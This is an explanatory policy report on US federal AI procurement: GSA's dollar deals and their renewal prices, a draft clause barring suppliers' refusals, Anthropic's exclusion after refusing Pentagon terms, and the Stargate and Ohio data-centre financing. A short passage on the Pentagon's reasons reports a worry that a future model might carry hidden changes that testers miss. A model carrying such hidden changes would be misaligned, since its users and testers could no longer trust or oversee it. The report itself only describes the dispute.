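Behavioural lock-in is hard to distinguish from customers liking a product. If staff keep using Claude because it is better, the agency isn't locked in. The test would be whether they stay when something better or much cheaper is available. People can also become dependent on chatbots in general without depending on any particular one. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, and it raised the concern that more would do so if agencies took the approved tools away. This general dependence would make it hard for an agency to give up AI, but it wouldn't give any single lab much power over the price.

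Still, Tillipman's advice is sensible even if the diagnosis is not quite right. Tillipman advises agencies to negotiate while the price is a dollar, because their bargaining power "will not survive renewal". They should get binding prices for after the promotion, limit the size of pilots and track how dependent they are becoming, so that they have "the capacity to walk away". GSA should make companies publish their full terms as a condition of joining OneGov.

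### GSA's answer, and how it counts savings

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. In the Q&A accompanying its list of deals, it points out that agencies can choose among products and must still follow the ordinary ordering rules, including getting quotes. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued that the old system had deprived the government of its bargaining power. Agencies bought the same software separately, through resellers, at different prices and on different terms. Buying as one customer brings what she called "the weight of the federal government" to the negotiation.

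Stanton and Tillipman can both be right. One big buyer will usually get a better price than dozens of small ones, but any buyer will get a worse price once it can't switch vendors. Buying centrally also makes a poor term more harmful, because if GSA accepts one, every agency that uses the deal gets it too.

GSA also defends the agreements by citing OneGov's savings, which by September 2026 it put at about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements that had "expanded access" for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The employee figure counts access rather than use, so someone who has never opened Gemini is included if their agency ordered it. OpenAI told FedScoop in August that it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

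The announcement did not explain how the savings were calculated, but the spokesperson's example, which multiplied the old catalogue price by the number of users, is a strong clue. Divided among 3.5 million employees, $1.4 billion is $400 each, or about the price of two ChatGPT subscriptions at $191. That would fit a calculation in which many employees received two or more chatbots and GSA counted each at the full catalogue price. If so, most of the saving is on subscriptions that nobody would have bought, because no department was about to spend $191 a year on a chatbot for every member of staff, let alone two. The government got a valuable product almost free, but this doesn't mean it has $1.4 billion left over to spend on something else.

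### What happened when the offers ran out

The renewals began in September 2026. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, gave these terms on 25 November:

| Lab | Price in 2025 | Price in late November 2026 | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
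| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per organisation | $0.42 per organisation | March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. Under OpenAI's 27-month deal, agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order or commitment. Anthropic extended its dollar offer by a month, to the end of October, and then agreed to similar terms with a smaller discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Both companies also opened their offers to state, local and tribal governments. Google extended its 47-cent price twice, first to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). xAI's offer is still in its original term.

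In August 2025, GSA launched a free alternative of its own, USAi, a secure platform where agencies can experiment with AI models. At the start of September 2026, it began charging a platform fee plus the cost of whatever an agency uses, according to Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. So agencies lost a free way to compare models just before the dollar deals for ChatGPT and Claude ended, when comparing them would have been most useful.

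Stanton explained the change by saying that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase, and that paying for use was the natural next step now that AI was part of their regular work. This fairly describes a successful trial, but it is also roughly what Tillipman predicted, as a seller would describe it.

Two of the four labs moved from a dollar to half price or a little more within about 15 months. This was foreseeable, since Barbaccia had said he didn't expect the renewals to cost a dollar. Tillipman's prediction about bargaining power looks too pessimistic so far. GSA got a large discount for more than two years, and agencies can stop paying whenever they like. An agency with no bargaining power would presumably have had to accept a long commitment at close to the full price. Google's price also helps agencies' bargaining position, since any agency that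 finds ChatGPT too expensive can get Gemini for 47 cents, at least until the end of February.

Unless the contracts also freeze the labs' list prices, a lab could charge agencies more by raising those prices while keeping the percentage discount the same. Charging by use also makes bills hard to predict. FedScoop cited the research firm Gartner's complaint that AI companies don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a small group of heavy users can run up a disproportionate share of the cost. An agency with a fixed annual budget may find unpredictable bills harder to manage than a high but known price per user.

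The agencies' bills and the number of agencies that switch will be a better test. If many agencies keep paying for Claude and ChatGPT while Gemini costs 47 cents, either those products are much better or Tillipman was right about habit. Two months of paid use is too little to tell.

### A standard clause for every supplier

While the dollar deals were still running, GSA moved to standardise the terms AI companies must accept. On 6 March 2026, about a week after the Trump administration's governmentwide ban on Anthropic, it published a draft clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026), GSA meant to put the clause in all solicitations and contracts where a company supplies AI to the government or uses AI to do the work. The second category is broad, and the law firm Baker Botts noted that it would include an analytics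 product with an AI feature or a document system with AI-powered search.

Much of the draft was about data. A supplier could not use government data to train or improve a model for other customers or for any commercial purpose, and it had to protect the data and report security incidents. Most agencies would want these rules, as would most citizens whose tax or health records they hold. The draft also covered portability, which should make changing suppliers easier, and required "American AI", according to Lawfare.

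Other parts were about who controls the model. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a licence, irrevocable for the length of the contract, that would let the government use the system "for any lawful government purpose". A supplier could not refuse to produce an output or analysis because of its own discretionary policies, and the clause would override a company's terms of service if the two conflicted. This is close to the all-lawful-uses term that Anthropic refused from the Pentagon, but it would apply to civilian agencies and to every company.

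Suppliers would also have to follow "Unbiased AI Principles", which forbid "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers. The government could run automated tests for such judgments and suspend a system that failed. A supplier that didn't comply could lose the contract and have to pay the reasonable costs of removing its system, according to LexBlog. Under this clause, the administration of the day would decide which answers are ideological.

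Companies on GSA's schedule, the catalogue that agencies order from, would have 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place. Baker Botts added that breaking the clause could expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

The government has a good argument for at least part of this. A benefits office or a tax authority acts under laws that Congress passed, and it would be odd for a software company to decide which lawful tasks the agency may do with its product, since spreadsheet makers have no such say. The counterargument is that the law permits some uses it probably would not if Congress had considered AI, such as buying commercial data about millions of people and having a model read all of it. Until Congress updates the law, a lab's own limits are one of the few obstacles to such uses, and the clause would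 remove those limits from every supplier at once. A lab could still refuse the clause, but it would then lose its place on the schedule, which is the easiest way to sell to every civilian agency.

The draft leaves the labs some room because, according to Holland & Knight, its ban on refusals would not oblige a company to retrain its model. A model trained to decline certain requests might therefore continue to do so, even though the company could no longer forbid those requests by contract. How much protection this offers depends on whether officials would treat such training as a discretionary policy, which they might well do.

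Strong industry objections led GSA to revise the text and issue it as a formal proposed rule on 17 June 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many of them still critical. The main complaint was about responsibility. Palantir, one of the companies whose platforms offer other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform to rules about models it doesn't control. Nvidia, the chip maker, worried that the rule would in effect shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and no way of meeting its conditions.

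That would be a perverse result for a government worried about lock-in, because a supplier can't take away an open-weight model. More than 230 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had made a similar point in a July letter defending such models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, added that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether and argued that the agency had no authority to make it.

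These complaints are mostly about liability and cost, and a revision could address many of them without changing the licence for any lawful purpose. The rule was still a proposal when comments closed in August, but GSA can put terms in its own deals without a final rule. The agency says September's OpenAI agreement already incorporates "GSA’s AI terms and conditions" to safeguard government data. The announcement doesn't list those terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has accepted anything like the March draft's ban on refusals.

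### Claude in the civilian agencies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon spread to civilian agencies almost immediately. In late February 2026 the Trump administration told the whole government to stop using the company's products. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its schedule, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said they were complying, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini. In May, GSA's list of OneGov deals included Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity but not Claude.

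By August Claude was back on the list at a dollar, and in October GSA agreed the new bulk discount that runs until January 2029. Throughout this time, the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a danger to national security. A California judge found the Pentagon's designation of the company to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), while a federal appeals court in Washington backed the company's removal from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*).

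HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, a couple of months after doing the same with ChatGPT (FedScoop, *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*). On 19 October 2026, with the dollar deal about to expire, it announced that it intended to give Anthropic a no-bid contract to keep the service running while it prepared for competitive bidding. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, also linked the plan to the deal's expiry.

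HHS justified this by arguing that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Most business chatbots do these things, including the one HHS had already given to the same people. The argument works only because HHS defined the need as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which only Anthropic can provide.

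Tillipman told FedScoop (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026) that the HHS notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that if switching was too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. Tillipman said that avoiding the inconvenience of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition. HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions. In the award's favour, it is meant to be limited and temporary, and cutting off a tool that staff already use would be wasteful if Anthropic then won a place in the later competition.

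The best evidence so far for behavioural lock-in comes from HHS, which said in March that it was complying with an order to phase Claude out, but by October was telling other suppliers that no other model would meet its needs. The lock-in is far from absolute, though, because the FDA's move to Gemini shows that parts of the same department can change models when required to.

The episode also suggests that lock-in, though it can hurt the public, can help a lab stay independent of the government. When a lab is in a dispute with one part of the government, officials who want to punish it have to inconvenience colleagues at agencies that would rather keep its product. Anthropic kept a place in the civilian government after refusing the Pentagon, and the habits agencies formed while its product cost a dollar a year may have helped. This protection lasts only while agencies depend on the lab,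 and HHS's planned competition, which would make awards to several suppliers, could reduce that dependence.

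## Stargate and federal help with data centres

The government pays the labs little for their software, but it can do much more to help or hinder the data centres that run it. These data centres need chips, land and huge amounts of electricity, and federal officials have some say over each. The best-known building programme is OpenAI's Stargate, which many people mistake for a government project.

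### A private venture launched at the White House

Stargate was a private company, but Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day in office, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle stood beside him. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump promised to help the companies get electricity, through emergency declarations if necessary, but he offered no federal money.

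The joint company seems to have built very little. Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said that it had no staff and had developed no data centres for OpenAI, because the partners disagreed about who should lead. That report is second-hand, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* had also noticed that OpenAI and Oracle were planning "Stargate Sites" outside the joint venture, apparently without SoftBank. Stargate is now mostly a name for data centres that other companies build and OpenAI uses. Four of the sites show how the roles divide:

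| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned computing capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe and two investment firms | Oracle | 0.8 gigawatts | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1.4 gigawatts | Nothing online by July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 0.9 gigawatts | Nothing online by July 2026 |
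| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Unclear | 8 gigawatts | First 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres, counted seven American sites in April in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) and expected them to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Only the Abilene site was operating in April. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* relayed reports that it went offline for days at a time during its first winter. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there in March 2026, and Microsoft took the capacity.

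According to Epoch AI, Abilene had 618 megawatts of computing power by September, at an estimated cost of $23.4 billion, less than 5% of the $500 billion target. The other sites have cost money too, but almost half of the four years have passed.

### Help for anyone who builds

Some federal help is available to any company with a large enough project. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that offered faster permits to projects including data centres that need at least 100 megawatts of new power. The order also directed agencies to make federal land available and the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans and loan guarantees. That October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the federal electricity regulator for rules that would connect large users to the grid faster.

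The 2025 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. The deduction is worth most to companies with large taxable profits, so it probably helps Google more than OpenAI. The same law raised a tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%, but data centres do not qualify.

Trade policy affects data centres because factories in Asia make most of the chips they use. The administration exempted servers and many chips from the country-by-country tariffs it announced in April 2025. When it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted those meant for American data centres. Labs that build abroad also depend on export policy. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, which can receive American chips only if the Commerce Department approves.

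In return, the administration has made demands of technology companies. In March 2026 Trump called them to the White House and asked them to commit to developing their own power supplies, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. This was meant to keep data centres from raising other people's electricity bills, which had become a political problem for the companies and the president.

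### The Ohio campus

The federal government is much more deeply involved in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to rent most of a campus around a former uranium enrichment plant. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of computing, according to OpenAI (2026). Most headlines, including Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, used the figure for planned power generation, which is 10 gigawatts. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data centre under the 20-year lease, and OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it becomes available. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy, in which it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*.

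The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing part of the old plant to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which has promised to pay for a faster cleanup. The first buildings may go up on private land, though. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy's permit applications identified a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the site. OpenAI says the project will use both federal and private land.

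Foreign-government money will also support the power plants. Japan pledged to invest up to $550 billion in the United States, and in return Trump set a 15% tariff on most Japanese imports instead of the 25% he had threatened. Of that pledge, $33.3 billion will fund 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in Ohio. According to Power Magazine, Japan will provide its money mainly as loans and guarantees through public institutions such as the Japan Bank for International Cooperation.

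The terms give the president unusual control. An American committee recommends projects, and the president alone decides which to propose to Japan. If Japan refuses to fund one, the United States can raise tariffs on Japan. For each approved project, the United States sets up and controls a company. The two governments split the cash evenly until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States takes 90%. Even PJM, which runs the regional electricity grid, did not know about the Ohio plant until the administration announced it.

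If these terms apply in full, the US government will control the company behind the power plants and eventually take most of the profit. Baxtel, a data-centre website, reported that the government would own the plants outright, although the Energy Department has announced only that SB Energy will build them. Either way, the government would be a landlord on the campus and earn money from its electricity, so it would have a financial interest in OpenAI paying its bills. That interest would be separate from any proposal for the government to own shares in OpenAI.

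The government's case for the project is fairly strong on paper. Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that federal assets such as land would help add power, create jobs and win the AI race. The project would also speed up the cleanup of a contaminated site, and SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines rather than leave the bill to local customers. Others doubt that anyone can build something this big. Gearino (2026) found in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise.

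Federal officials are also helping with permits. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) announced in June that the campus had joined FAST-41, a programme that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their timetables. It was the first project to join in the programme's computing category. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* notes that FAST-41 does not waive environmental law. The timetable sets a target of late December 2026 for finishing key parts of the federal review.

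State and local officials also have a say. Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete in July and asked for more information. In November state regulators were still considering the first gas plant, of 1.7 gigawatts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Pike County (2026), rather than the federal government, has proposed a large tax concession. It would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments that would reach $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings.

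### The backstop

OpenAI once appeared to want federal help with financing, as well as land and permits. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that banks, private equity and perhaps the government could help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". With such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI could not, so lenders would charge less. At the time OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and annualized revenue of about $20 billion.

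The reaction was hostile, and Friar backtracked the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Altman wrote the next day that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

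The retraction did not rule out other kinds of help. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In late October the company had also asked the White House's science office to extend the 35% chip-factory tax credit to AI servers and data centres. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion. Companies often ask for tax credits, and a credit doesn't make taxpayers liable for a company's debts, so Altman could seek one and reject a guarantee without contradicting himself. But Friar's idea was less outlandish than the reaction suggested, because Trump's July order had listed loan guarantees among the ways to support data centres.

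OpenAI eventually got a guarantee from Nvidia, its main chip supplier. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed reports of talks in July. The figure had fallen to a maximum of $105 billion by the time the companies signed in August, according to Fortune (2026).

Nvidia's guarantee, which is not a loan to OpenAI, covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. If OpenAI stops paying on the lease for any reason, including insolvency, someone will have to find a new tenant or sell the property. Nvidia would then pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the new lease or sale brought in. According to Data Center Frontier, OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but OpenAI may be unable to do so if it is insolvent.

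Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to take the risk because the campus will use only its hardware. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. It says that frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, and that the arrangement is not circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the rent. This is true as long as OpenAI can pay. But by guaranteeing the rent so that OpenAI can buy its products, Nvidia has made itself dependent on OpenAI's finances, and a slump in AI spending would hurt both companies at once.

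For now, the private guarantee means that taxpayers are not liable for OpenAI's rent, and it leaves OpenAI less dependent on the government than a federal backstop would have. It is less clear that the government would refuse to help if the Ohio project failed. Sacks's argument that other labs could replace a failed one makes sense for chatbots, but a half-finished campus on federal land, with money owed to Japan on its power plants, would be harder to abandon.

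### What rivals get

OpenAI is the only one of the four labs with an announced lease at one of these converted nuclear sites. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at another former uranium plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. It also chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. ABC News' report on the two projects names no lab as a tenant, so a rival could still rent space at either site.

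OpenAI's advantage in Ohio came largely through SoftBank, which already had the site when OpenAI was publicly confirmed as the tenant. The administration picked SoftBank, a Japanese company that suited a Japanese trade deal and was already OpenAI's partner, rather than directly choosing OpenAI over Google or Anthropic.

The other labs have relied more on private sites. Google can pay for data centres out of its parent company's profits, and in November it announced a $17 billion one in Wyoming. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that Google promised to cover that site's full electricity costs, as Anthropic had in February for its own data centres. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme with the cloud company Fluidstack in late 2025, and xAI built its first large computing centre in a disused factory in Memphis.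 All of them benefit from the tax rules and tariff exemptions, and any of them can apply for faster permits.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has been open to all four labs. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The plan is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments on one platform where AI models can propose and test ideas. The research subjects include nuclear energy, new materials and national security.

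In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, as well as chip makers and cloud companies. These were memoranda of understanding, which state an intention to work together and usually don't commit anyone to a purchase. The labs offered models and technical help in return for working with scientists whose problems and data few other customers can match. The government gets several models to compare. This is close to an even-handed programme, but taking part gives a lab little security, since the governmentwide ban on Anthropic two months after the announcement also covered the Energy Department.

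Any lab can use the general rules, but officials have discretion over the biggest individual deals. OpenAI and its partners have benefited most from those deals so far. They were also willing to attempt a project large enough to need the government's cooperation, while a lab that builds smaller sites on private land needs less federal help.

### What officials could withhold

None of the published terms makes help with the Ohio campus conditional on what OpenAI lets the military do with its models, but the government could put pressure on the company without such a clause. The Energy Department could be slow to release cleaned-up land, the Army Corps of Engineers, which leads the federal review, could ask for another study, and the president could favour a different project for Japan's money. A company can challenge an outright refusal in court, but it would struggle to prove that an extra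 six months of review was a punishment.

Trade decisions could do more financial damage. A 25% tariff on half of Nvidia's lowest estimate of the value of one generation of equipment in Ohio would cost almost $19 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon has committed about $2 million under OpenAI's prototype agreement.

OpenAI's plans depend a good deal on the Ohio campus. NVIDIA puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA equipment through 2030, and the first part of the campus accounts for roughly a third of that. The early stages are at less risk, because the first 800 megawatts can rely largely on the existing grid and much of the construction may be on private land. OpenAI also has other sites and could rent more capacity from cloud companies, at a price.

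Officials also have reasons to hesitate before holding up the campus. A delay would hurt SoftBank, Nvidia, a local utility and thousands of construction workers, and could postpone the government's own income from the power plants. FAST-41's public timetables would make a deliberate delay easier to spot. No evidence has emerged that the administration has threatened OpenAI's sites, or that federal help with them influenced OpenAI's decision to work on classified networks.

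The labs may need federal support more as local opposition to data centres grows. Deutscher reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 on a campaign that supported curbs on data-centre construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures to restrict AI infrastructure. A month earlier, OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone had formed a lobbying group whose first task was to stop states from blocking data centres (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). A company that wants the federal government to overrule the states has another reason to stay on good terms with whoever runs it. When Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract term in February 2026, it had no announced campus on federal land that officials could delay. OpenAI would have to consider the risk of such a delay in any similar dispute.

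## Anthropic's refusal and its exclusion from Pentagon systems

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most such uses but objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Within a week, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally found the company to be a national security risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

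### The two exceptions

Anthropic had always prohibited the military from using Claude for the two purposes above, though its rules for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026, those rules allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and when CDAO signed the company's prototype agreement in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

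The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Exempting Anthropic would then have required an exception to his order, but his officials kept exchanging draft language with the company for another two months.

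Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two kinds of reasons for the exceptions. The first was technical. The company didn't think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and feared that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The second was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing laws. A manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's limitations, but the second reason is a view about what the law ought to forbid, and it is easier to see why officials resented hearing that from a supplier. In an email of 15 January, Amodei stressed the technical reasons and said that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But the objection was not purely technical, because the company also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict the purpose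 for which its founders created it.

The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's exceptions for those uses would not have prevented anything the military currently wanted to do, and dropping them would have made little difference to Anthropic unless a later official changed the policy. The dispute was mostly about who would decide whether to allow those uses if that happened.

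The dispute was also about emergencies. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin found nothing else in the record to support that description, and the proposal would have loosened the limits by giving the military a way to obtain exceptions. Still, an officer facing an incoming attack would probably not be reassured by a procedure that required calling Anthropic for an exception.

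### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his many other vendors had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The threat to exclude Claude as a risk to the military was hard to reconcile with the threat to compel its supply because the military needed it.

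Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during those months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

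The ban on doing business went much further than military work. Lin gave examples in the March *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Trump's order barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's barred companies whose customer-service chatbots ran on Claude from being defence contractors.

Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit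 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's account, dates it to 6 March. The deadline fell at the start of September in either case.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude, or change its behavior, during an operation that crossed one of the company's red lines. He wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and had grown hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

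After Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. Nor can it update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against any of this in the San Francisco litigation. By the summer it had stopped defending its claim there that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that testers would miss.

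This concern is reasonable, but it applies to every lab's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its case therefore depended on whether it had reason to trust Anthropic less than the other labs.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. The laws use similar terms for the danger but define it differently, and Congress assigned challenges under the newer law to a single court.

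| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 effort to protect military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
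| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

Either law lets an agency refuse to buy from a company for certain systems and bar contractors from using that company's products in their work for the agency. Officials must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An obvious alternative here was to buy from another company and ask contractors to do the same. According to Lin, the record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered before it used the older law.

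On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and its designation under the older law. The same day it petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) over its designation under the newer law. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination under the newer law, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after filing. It had to win both cases to end its exclusion, because either designation alone would let the Pentagon keep excluding it.

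The first rulings followed this division. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended all three measures before her but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. Contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, but civilian agencies could return to it, and some did.

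### The San Francisco decision

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had misused the older law, because Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and the law did not authorise a ban on unrelated business. Anthropic lost only a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

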